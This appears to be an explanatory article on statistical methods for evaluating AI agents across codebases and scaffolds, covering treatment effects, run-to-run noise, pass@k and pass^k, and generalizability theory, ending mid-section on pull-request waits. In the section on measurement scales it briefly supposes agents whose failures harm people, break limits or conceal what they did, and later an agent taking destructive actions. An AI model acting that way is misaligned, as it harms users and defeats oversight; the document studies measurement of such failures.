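# Measuring how AI agent behaviour varies across users, codebases and contexts

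## What an average score can hide

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. A coding agent, for example, reads a software project's files, edits some of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Before companies give agents work in programming, customer service or scientific research, they want to know how often the agents will succeed and how often they will do damage. The usual answer is a single score averaged over a large set of tasks, which may be a poor guide for any one user or codebase (the source code of a piece of software). Medicine has the same problem with drugs that help on average, and statisticians who work on clinical trials have built many of the tools for dealing with it.

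To act, the model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and turns its output into actions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, also counts the prompts and control logic as part of the scaffold. The model and scaffold work in a setting, which is made up of the user, codebase, tools, instructions and circumstances of a particular job. Examples of settings include a bank's payments code with a rule against touching the live database, and a student's weekend project with no rules.

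### How many runs become one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of marking them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, has 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. For each issue, the agent writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs the project's tests. If they pass, the task counts as solved. An agent that solves 396 of the 500 scores 79.2%.

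Agents can behave differently each time they attempt a task, so careful evaluators run each task several times. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe how the evaluator then calculates the share of successful runs for each task and takes the mean of those shares across all tasks to get an aggregate score. In their example, the agent has a 20% chance of success on a task that comes up three quarters of the time and an 80% chance on the only other task. The mean is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%, which doesn't match the agent's chance of success on either task.

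The scaffold can change an agent's average score substantially. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found public SWE-bench Verified results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine scaffolds. It solved 168 issues in the weakest and 317 in the strongest, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Different teams submitted those results at different times, so some of the range probably comes from effort and tuning. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran their own comparison on 39 tasks that involve reproducing a result from a scientific paper's code. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of them in one scaffold and 51.3% in another.

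So a score belongs to a model and scaffold together, and how far it can be trusted depends on the claim it is used to support. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this reliability for a set of agent benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models, which should hold when the scaffold changes, scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

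An average score also depends on the mix of tasks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that 231 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites. Two come from the plotting library Seaborn and one from Flask, a smaller web framework. An agent that fails the Flask task loses only 0.2 percentage points, but for a team that maintains Flask, that task is the benchmark's only direct evidence about its own code.

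### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose two agents attempt the same 1,000 tasks, 100 in each of ten codebases. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time in every codebase. Agent B succeeds 98% of the time in nine of them and 18% of the time in the tenth. Both solve 900 tasks, so both have an average score of 90%.

If the team that owns the tenth codebase relied on that figure for Agent B, it would expect 10 failures in 100 tasks and get 82. The other nine teams would each expect 10 failures and get 2. Their error is less harmful, but they might turn down an excellent agent or spend money on checking work that hardly needs it. With Agent A, every team would get the number of failures it expected.

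The 90% average is enough for some decisions. A company that must pick one agent for all ten codebases, uses them equally, and is harmed equally by every failure has no reason to prefer A to B, since it will see 100 failures either way. But each of those conditions matters. If half of the company's tasks come from the tenth codebase, Agent B's success rate drops to 58% while Agent A's stays at 90%. And if the company can use different agents for different codebases, it can reach an overall rate of 97.2% by using A for the tenth and B for the rest, an option that the two averages alone don't reveal.

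Real gaps between codebases can be about this large. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports results on the benchmark of the same name, a harder successor to SWE-bench. In some codebases in the public part, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while in others certain models solved more than half.

Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), written for developers, makes a similar distinction. It recommends using benchmark averages to rule out clearly inadequate models and to detect when a new version is worse, but advises against using them to choose a model for one's own code. It also claims that a score carries no information about a use case outside the benchmark. That seems too strong, since the article would also rule out a model for scoring 30%. An average over other people's codebases is weak evidence about yours, and how weak depends on how much codebases differ.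 Statisticians call real differences of this sort heterogeneity.

### Levels and effects

So far the question has been how often an agent fails in each setting, which is the level of failure. People often confuse this with the effect of a change, which is how much a new model, a warning or a permission rule, for example, alters the failure rate in each setting. Settings can differ in level without differing in effect, and vice versa.

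Milletarì and Kundu have data that distinguish the two. They compared a model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning (further training that rewards success) on simulated office work in five lines of business, with about 100 tasks in each.

| Line of business | Success before | Success after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 8.6 |
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% | 14.5 |
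| Consulting services | 45.7% | 54.5% | 8.8 |
| Booking | 53.4% | 62.7% | 9.3 |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% | 3.9 |

Insurance and banking started at the same level, but the training helped banking far more. Consulting and booking started almost 8 points apart and gained about the same amount. Each gain has a standard error of roughly one point, so the half-point difference in gains between consulting and booking is within the margin of error, while the difference between insurance and banking is unlikely to be due to chance.

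The two questions serve different decisions. A manager deciding where to place a few human reviewers needs levels, because the reviewers should go where the agent fails most. A manager deciding where to switch on a new permission rule needs effects, because the rule may do nothing where failures are most common. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the same caution about patients: a group at high risk need not respond differently to treatment. Statisticians call a difference in effect size between subgroups an interaction, and tests for interactions are notoriously error-prone.

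### What a treatment effect is

Researchers use the word treatment for any option that they want to compare with another. Let the treatment be a new model version, and take a single task. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the new version does the task and Y(0) for the outcome if the old one does, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. These are the potential outcomes, an idea that Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, trace to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and to Donald Rubin, who made it popular in the 1970s. The treatment effect on the task is

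Y(1) − Y(0).

It equals 1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if the choice makes no difference.

When two treatments are compared on the same subject, only one of the two possible outcomes ever happens. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. The paper contrasts this with a light switch, which one can flick both ways and feel sure of having seen both outcomes, at least until the light starts flickering for no apparent reason. Testing agents on a benchmark is fairly close to flicking the switch, because the evaluator can restore the codebase to its earlier state and run the other version on the same task. But the same version may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so one run of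 each doesn't settle the comparison. In deployment, the evaluator usually can't even restore the earlier state, because the user asks once, accepts or rejects the work, and moves on.

Averaging avoids the problem. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over all tasks, equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so the two means can be estimated from different tasks. The evaluator gives some tasks to the new version and others to the old one, then subtracts the old version's success rate from the new version's.

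The average effect can hide as much as the average score did. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, imagine 20 people, of whom 10 would die with a heart transplant and 10 would die without one. The average effect is zero. Yet the transplant changes the fate of 12 of them: it saves 6 and kills 6. Something very similar turned up when Nadgir and colleagues put the model Claude Opus 4.5 into two scaffolds. It scored 82.1% in both, but the outcomes disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks, which means that each scaffold solved 6 tasks that the other failed. (Part of this may be the flickering, and the two set-ups also had different reasoning settings.)

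Between the average over everything and the unobservable effect on one task lies the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. It is the average effect among cases that share given characteristics:

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Here X stands for whatever the evaluator has recorded about a case, and x for one value of it. If X is the programming language, the CATE for Python is the average effect over all Python tasks. If X also includes the size of the codebase, large Python codebases have their own CATE, estimated from fewer tasks. The CATE is still an average however much X includes, so two tasks with identical recorded characteristics can respond in opposite ways.

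### Why randomisation matters

Subtracting one version's success rate from the other's measures the effect of an upgrade only if both versions get similar tasks. When users choose the version themselves, the tasks often differ. Suppose the old and new versions both fail on 5% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Developers send most of their hard tasks to the new version, hoping it will do better, so 80% of its tasks are hard, compared with 20% of the old version's. The new version then fails 25% of the time and the old one 10%, and the company wrongly concludes that the upgrade raised the failure rate by 15 percentage points.

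If a coin toss decides which version gets each task, both versions get the same proportion of hard tasks, apart from luck, and the same holds for characteristics nobody recorded. Bi and colleagues call this condition exchangeability, which means that the option a case receives is unrelated to its potential outcomes, given the characteristics in X. They also require that the recorded outcome be the one for the option the case received, and that every kind of case have some chance of receiving each option. That last condition fails easily in practice. If the owners of one codebase forbid the new version, data from that codebase can't show the new version's effect there.

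Random assignment determines which version a task gets, but not which codebase the task comes from. A randomised comparison can therefore establish that the new version helps more in one codebase than in another, but further work is needed to establish whether the reason is the language, the quality of the tests or the habits of the people who work there.

### The size of a difference depends on the scale

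Suppose a new version of an agent raises the rate of a safety-relevant failure, meaning an action that harms people, breaks an instruction or limit, or conceals what the agent did. The rate goes from 1% to 2% in one codebase and from 10% to about 18% in another. Is the effect the same in both?

Two correct analyses can disagree about whether an effect is the same size in two codebases. Here the failure rate rises from 1% to 2% in the first codebase and from 10% to about 18.3% in the second. By subtraction, the effect is larger in the second, with about 83 more failures per 1,000 tasks compared with 10 more in the first. But many analysts work with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of failure go from 1/99 to 2/98 in the first codebase and from 10/90 to about 18.3/81.7 in the second. The odds ratio, which is the odds under one condition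 divided by the odds under the other, is 2.02 in each. An analyst who uses logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, works on this scale and will find that the effect is the same size in both codebases.

Clinical researchers often find that which group benefits more from a treatment depends on how they measure the effect. *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from the US drug regulator, the FDA, in which a drug raises the response rate from 33.3% to 80% in one group of patients and from 4% to 25% in the rest. The first group benefits more when the effect is measured as a difference (46.7 percentage points against 21), but the second benefits more when it is measured as a ratio (6.25 against 2.4). The odds ratio is 8 in both groups. Analysts cannot always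 find a scale on which the effect is constant. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if the treatment and the characteristic that defines the groups both influence the outcome, the effect must differ between groups on at least one of the additive and multiplicative scales.

Odds ratios can also mislead as a summary of many settings, because pooling groups can change the odds ratio even when it is the same in every group. If the FDA's two groups are equally large and an analyst pools them without recording who belongs to which, the overall odds ratio is about 4.8, although it is 8 in each group. The overall difference in percentage points, by contrast, is the average of the group differences, weighted by group size.

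Whether to use differences or ratios depends on the decision. Colnet and colleagues give figures for a blood-pressure treatment that multiplies the risk of stroke by 0.6 in patients at both mild and moderate risk. Doctors would have to treat 167 mild-risk patients to prevent one stroke, but only 13 moderate-risk patients, because the treatment reduces their risk by more in absolute terms. A company that wants to know how many extra incidents an upgrade will cause, and where, also needs differences. Ratios are more useful for very rare failures, where a tripling from one in a million to three in a million is a difference of only 0.0002 percentage points and would be lost in rounding. If evaluators publish the failure rate under both options for each setting, readers can calculate either measure.

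## Separating real differences between settings from run-to-run noise

An agent's results will differ between settings even if the agent works equally well in all of them. Suppose a company tests an agent in 20 codebases, with 10 tasks in each, and the true success rate is 80% everywhere. The expected result is 8 successes per codebase, but only about 30% of codebases will get exactly 8. The rest will get more or fewer by luck, just as ten tosses of a fair coin often don't give five heads. The standard deviation of the observed success rates is

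√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.126,

or about 13 percentage points.

People tend to notice extreme results, and with many codebases extreme results are common. Any one codebase has a 3.3% chance of scoring 50% or less, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.967^20, or about 49%. On average, two of the 20 will score 100%. A manager who saw a 50% next to a 100% would probably conclude, wrongly, that the agent suits some codebases better than others.

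The manager might then rewrite the agent's instructions for the codebase that scored 50% and test the agent there again on ten new tasks. Even if the new instructions have no effect, the expected score is 80%, so they will seem to have added 30 points. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

### Splitting the variance

An evaluator can estimate how much of the spread between codebases is real by calculating how much spread run-to-run noise alone would produce and subtracting it. The subtraction uses variances (squared standard deviations) because, unlike standard deviations, they add up when the sources are uncorrelated.

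Write p for a codebase's true success rate, p̂ for the observed rate and n for the number of tasks. The observed rate is the true rate plus an error due to luck. Whatever p is, the error averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with p and the two variances add. For a codebase with true rate p, the variance of the error is p(1 − p)/n. Therefore

Var(p̂) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n.

Var(p) is the between-setting variance, which measures how much the true rates differ. The other term is the within-setting variance, the luck that remains after n tasks. Since E[p(1 − p)] equals m(1 − m) − Var(p), where m is the mean rate, the evaluator can solve for the unknown part:

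Var(p) = [Var(p̂) − m(1 − m)/n] / (1 − 1/n).

In the example of identical codebases, the expected variance of the observed rates and m(1 − m)/n are both 0.016, so their difference, the between-setting variance, is zero.

Now suppose the company gets the same 80% average, but the observed rates have a variance of 0.04, which is a standard deviation of 20 points. The between-setting variance is (0.04 − 0.016)/0.9, or about 0.027, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points. Dividing 0.027 by 0.04 gives a reliability of about 0.67, which means two thirds of the variance in the observed rates comes from real differences and one third from luck. If all 20 codebases had the same true rate, a variance this large would come up less than once in a thousand tests. The company can therefore be confident that its codebases differ, but much less confident about which ones are bad.

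A closely related figure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of total variance that lies between groups. For pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) grouped by codebase, for instance, it is the share of the variance in acceptance that lies between codebases. In the company's test, a single task's outcome has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the ICC is 0.027/0.16, or about 0.17. The reliability of an average over n tasks follows from it:

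reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC).

With an ICC of 0.17, reliability is 0.67 for 10 tasks per codebase and 0.95 for 100. A low ICC therefore mostly means that little can be learned about a codebase from one task, and the differences between codebases can still matter a good deal.

### Partial pooling

What should the company believe about a codebase that scored 50%? Taking the score at face value ignores luck, while assuming the overall average of 80% throws away the ten results. Partial pooling is a compromise. It moves each codebase's own average towards the overall average, and moves it further when the codebase has few data:

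estimate = m + reliability × (p̂ − m) = 0.80 + 0.67 × (0.50 − 0.80) ≈ 0.60.

Adding imaginary tasks at the average success rate gives the same answer. The variances in this example imply five such tasks, of which four succeed, so the estimate is (5 + 4)/(10 + 5) = 60%. If the codebase had scored 25 out of 50, the same five imaginary tasks would have less effect, and the estimate would be 29/55, or about 53%.

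The 60% is still uncertain by about 12 points either way, if the true rates follow a beta distribution (a common choice for proportions). Partial pooling also assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes the codebase from the others. If it is the company's only codebase in COBOL, the average of 19 Python codebases is a poor guide to it, and pooling may hide a real problem. The evaluator could address this by pooling only similar codebases. Pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average, but a team for which a failure would be a disaster might sensibly plan for a rate worse than 60%.

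### Tasks and repeated runs

Each task in the example ran only once, so its "luck" mixes the effect of which ten tasks the company happened to choose with run-to-run variation, meaning differences in outcome when the same agent repeats the same task in the same setting. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two with a three-level hierarchy. A scenario, roughly equivalent to a setting here, is a set of tools and a starting state, such as a simulated retailer's systems. An instance is one task in a scenario, and a sample is one attempt at an instance.

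Let ρ be the agent's chance of success on an instance, and τ² the variance of ρ across instances. If the evaluator runs M instances N times each, the variance of the scenario's average success rate is

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M.

More runs per instance shrink only the part due to run-to-run variation. More instances shrink both parts.

Evaluators who count repeated runs as new tasks underestimate the uncertainty in their results. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with each task's chance of success drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a range of about 43% to 53% for the true average. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, which widens the range to about 34% to 63%. Even with unlimited runs per task, the standard error would stay near 7 points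 because there would still be only 20 tasks.

The correct standard error depends on the question. If the evaluator cares only about those 20 tasks, only run-to-run variation matters, and the standard error is 2.0 points. If the 20 tasks stand in for future work of the same kind, it is 7.3 points. The figure of 2.5 is wrong in both cases. Most companies want to know about future work. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of that work, which benchmark tasks seldom are, and repeating the runs does not correct for an unrepresentative set.

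Milletarì and Kundu measured the gains from fine-tuning in five lines of business. The standard errors of those gains, about one point each, match what run-to-run variation alone would produce with 20 runs per task. The gains are therefore good evidence that the training helped more with the banking tasks in the test than with the insurance tasks. They are weaker evidence that it helps more with banking than with insurance in general, because the effect varied a lot from task to task. In banking, the success rate rose on 69 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7.

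### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on 60% of its runs might solve 60% of the tasks every time and never solve the others, or it might have a 60% chance of solving each task. These two agents have the same average success rate, but a user would find them very different to work with.

Two measures tell them apart. The chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k. For a task with success chance ρ,

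pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k and pass^k = ρ^k.

The evaluator calculates pass@5 and pass^5 for each task, then averages each measure over all tasks. With five attempts at each task, an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 60% on both measures. An agent with a 60% chance of solving every task on each attempt scores 99% on pass@5 and 8% on pass^5.

pass@k is the relevant measure when the user can cheaply recognise a good result, for example because the codebase has thorough tests, and can simply run the agent again. pass^k matters more when nobody checks the work or when a failure can't be undone. An agent that avoids some destructive action on 99% of tasks has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 tasks without it.

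An unbiased estimate of pass^k is the fraction of sets of k different runs in which every run succeeded. If a task succeeds on four runs out of five, there are ten pairs of different runs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate gives 0.64, and this method is too high on average because it in effect lets a run form a pair with itself. The usual standard error formula is also unreliable when every run has the same outcome. It gives zero, even though 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

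When Milletarì and Kundu applied these measures to their fine-tuned model, the average success rate had clearly risen and pass^k had also gone up, but pass@5 and pass@20 were about the same as before training. This is probably because training mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes do, and added few new ones. For a user who was already retrying failed tasks, the improvement may mainly save time and money.

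### How much repeated runs differ in practice

The largest study of repeated runs is Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus's *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They tested three open models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and many claimed improvements in agents are no larger than that.

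Half of the runs used a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token (a word or part of a word), and at zero the model should always pick the likeliest one. The results still varied, sometimes more than in the other half. The model Devstral 2 scored from 60.6% to 66.6% at temperature zero. This happens because the computers running the model make tiny rounding errors that depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling, and occasionally one of these errors changes which token the model picks.

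A one-token difference between two runs can lead to completely different behaviour. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens while working on a change to Django's pagination code. Then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched one file put the new code in the wrong place and failed, and the other succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of noise they found on the full 500-task benchmark, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Noise grows with the square root of the reduction in tasks, so a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks corresponds to about 11 points over ten tasks of the same kind. Repeating the same ten tasks in one codebase would therefore produce noise nearly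 as large as the 13 points in the 20-codebase example, without counting any variation from the choice of tasks.

All three models were fairly weak by late-2026 standards, but newer models also vary from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks scored as pass, partial or fail. Each model attempted the same 50 tasks five times. The share of tasks where a model's five attempts fell into more than one band ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

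On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sediqin and colleagues split the variance of Sonnet's scores into 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. That gives an ICC of 0.78, so more than a fifth of the variance was run-to-run noise. This ICC measures how much tasks differ, not how much codebases or users differ. Most of the noise came from a minority of tasks, and the typical task hardly varied between runs. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once, but passed only 12 of them every time.

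The results can be put side by side with those for two of the older agents:

| Agent and benchmark | All five succeed (pass^5) | Average run | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, SWE-bench Verified | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral 2 in the nano-agent scaffold, SWE-bench Verified | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Agents' Last Exam | 13.8% | 19.3% | 27.6% |

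The gaps show how much success depends on luck, but luck doesn't explain all of the results. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all five runs on only 0.5% of them. The actual figure is 15.5%, so some tasks are much easier for it than others.

Sediqin and colleagues also compared each task's first recorded score with the scores from its repeats. When a task had first passed and its repeats disagreed, the repeats scored lower on average, by 0.12 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. When a task had first failed and its repeats disagreed, the repeats scored higher on average. Across all tasks, the changes nearly cancelled out. This is regression to the mean again, and it is partly built in, because a task that starts with a pass has little room to rise.

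Measurements of run-to-run noise also vary between tests. In the test of 87 tasks, 25% of Sonnet's tasks changed band, compared with 46% in the separate test of 50 of those tasks. Sediqin and colleagues treat the difference as a sign that five runs are a small sample. But it looks rather large for chance alone, and the model or its servers may have changed between the tests.

Stronger models still vary from run to run. Sediqin and colleagues examined public runs of five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Between 27% and 42% of the 66 tasks changed between pass and fail over five runs. Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run but failed 21 of them at least once in later runs. Opus 5.5 was more consistent than its predecessor on this benchmark but less consistent on Agents' Last Exam, so consistency seems to depend on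 the work as well as the model.

### Scoring consistency

Some evaluators want to measure an agent's steadiness separately from its success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost similar amounts. Robustness is the share of its success rate that an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

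Their measure of outcome consistency for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if half succeed and half fail. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The preprint used a different formula that mistakenly gave zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous, according to the project's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Comparing results therefore requires knowing which version they come from.

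Even the corrected measure slightly overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs its expected score is 0.2, because five runs can never split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. The measure also counts failing a task every time as consistency. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a success rate of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76 for that old model on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service.

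Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and file handling. They conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy over two years of model releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Nearly all models handled broken tools well, but rewording the request made some of them noticeably worse.

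The latest results on the website, which go up to models from mid-2026, fit the same account. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its page for GPT-5.2 on the same test allow a direct comparison of a model with its predecessor:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Predictability | 0.695 | 0.844 |
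| Robustness | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The overall score is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness, and most of the rise comes from predictability. The gain in outcome consistency is tiny. This version of τ-bench has 26 tasks, so if one task went from five successes to three, the average would fall by 0.037, which is more than the difference between the models. On GAIA, Princeton University found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

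It is plausible that reliability lags behind accuracy, but this is hard to confirm because the two have different scales. Across the 15 agents on the website, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness was already close to its maximum for many older models, so it had little room to rise. The individual measures are more informative than the total. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the total because an average would hide rare disasters.

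### When more tasks don't help

Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and warn that other scaffolds might give different results. Repeating runs or adding tasks with the same scaffold can't show whether they would. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological tests and set out in a 1972 book, handles this kind of problem by splitting the variance into more than two parts.

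When a school ranks pupils by their essays, each mark depends on the pupil, on whether the topic suited them, and on whether the teacher marking it likes their style. If one teacher marks everything, setting more essays averages out the effect of the topics but not the teacher's taste. In the theory's terms, pupils are the objects of measurement, and topics and teachers are facets, the conditions over which the result should hold.

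Hardy and colleagues applied this to 29,923 agent runs from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Models take the place of pupils, tasks the place of essay topics and scaffolds the place of teachers. For a benchmark with n_t tasks and n_s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_t + V_MS/n_s + V_R/(n_t × n_s)).

V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_MT reflects models that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks, V_MS reflects models that suit particular scaffolds, and V_R is everything left over, including run-to-run variation. The general difficulty of a task and the general benefit of a scaffold don't appear, because effects that are equal for every model don't change how the models rank.

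As an invented example, suppose V_M is 1, V_MT is 2, V_MS is 1 and V_R is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because the V_MS term is divided by the number of scaffolds and so stays at 0.5. With 50 tasks and eight scaffolds, the reliability is 0.85.

Rankings of complete systems avoid this limit. A company that will deploy a model in a certain scaffold doesn't care whether the model would do as well in another, so differences due to the scaffold are part of what it wants to measure. All the remaining error shrinks as tasks are added. This is why, using the same data, Hardy and colleagues found rankings of systems much more reliable than rankings of models.

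Adding unlimited tasks to any one of the nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of its model rankings by at most an estimated 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a given number of tasks across all nine benchmarks improves reliability more than putting them all in one.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely model rankings would agree between two scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers.

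The exact figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, usually a general one and one built for that benchmark, and it is hard to estimate the variation between scaffolds from so few. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web's 0.15 runs from almost 0 to 0.58. Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If they are all about equally good, V_M is small and even an excellent benchmark will rank them poorly. But the argument about extra tasks holds whatever the exact figures are, as long as some models suit some scaffolds better than others.

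Codebases can take the place of scaffolds in the formula. Suppose an evaluator tests several models on 1,000 tasks in each of three codebases and wants to know which model is best for codebases in general. If the models' ranking depends on the codebase, the evaluator has only three observations of that effect, however many tasks they run in each one. The 3,000 tasks do show very precisely which model is best in each of the three codebases, which is all their owners need.

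## How agent results differ between codebases

Researchers who compare codebases usually compare repositories, which contain a project's code and the record of every change to it. Agents' results vary a lot between repositories, both on benchmarks and in everyday use. It is harder to tell how much of that variation is due to the repositories themselves, because their tasks, reviewers and often choice of agent also differ.

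### Success rates on benchmarks

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small coding agent based on Google's Gemma 4 E4B model 1,600 times on 248 tasks from 22 Python repositories. It succeeded in 20.2% of runs. Among the 13 repositories with between 10 and 24 tasks each, the success rate ranged from 7% in structlog, a logging library, to 34% in tenacity, a library for retrying failed operations. Nguyen calls this pattern firm, but it could easily be due to which tasks happened to come from each repository.

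The agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, never solving 83 of them and always solving 10. Run-to-run variation accounts for about a third of the variance in outcomes, and differences between tasks account for the rest. Even if all the repositories were equally hard, success rates on random sets of 15 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The observed rates for the 13 repositories also have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The repositories may well differ in difficulty, but these tasks are too few to show it.

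Testing more models on the same tasks doesn't help predict results on other tasks from the same codebase. In some SWE-Bench Pro codebases, every model did badly. The tasks tested there are clearly hard, but because all the models attempted the same ones, their failures are weaker evidence about other tasks from those codebases.

Outcomes cluster by task in larger datasets too. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 public runs of coding agents in four combinations of model and scaffold. The ICC for runs grouped by task was between 0.71 and 0.82. One combination had 67,074 runs on 6,306 tasks. With an ICC of 0.80 and equal numbers of runs per task, those runs measure the average success rate about as precisely as 7,700 different tasks with one run each. This ICC includes any differences between repositories, since a repository that is hard for agents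 will have mostly hard tasks.

Clustering can make a tool look more useful than it is. Srinivasan and colleagues trained several programs to predict from the first 20,000 tokens of a run whether it would fail. The programs were somewhat able to tell hard tasks from easy ones. But given a successful run and a failed run of the same task, they picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance.

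An improvement to an agent may also depend on the repository. Nguyen compared the small agent with a modified version on 128 tasks from 19 repositories, with four runs per task. The modified version succeeded in 118 of 512 runs and the original in 97, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. That is 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from run-to-run noise, so the change very probably helped on these tasks. But success rates rose in only nine repositories and fell in six, and most of the net gain came from three repositories with 27 tasks between them. Nguyen therefore ran a second test, which treats the repositories as a sample from a larger population. Its p-value of 0.04 was above the preset limit of 0.025, so Nguyen did not count the change as an improvement. The result on these tasks may still matter more to a team that owns one of the 19 repositories.

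### What repositories do with agents' pull requests

Benchmarks measure whether an agent's code passes tests. In everyday use, the agent opens a pull request, which a maintainer, a bot or the developer who launched the agent then merges or closes. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) studied how long pull requests wait to be merged or closed and how much that wait depends on the repository.

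The data come from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Russo used its 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), opened between late December 2024 and July 2025. The main analysis includes only repositories with at least ten agent pull requests, so that each has enough data to estimate its typical wait.

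The model for pull request i in repository j is

log(1 + hours) = average + effects of measured characteristics + u_j + e_ij.

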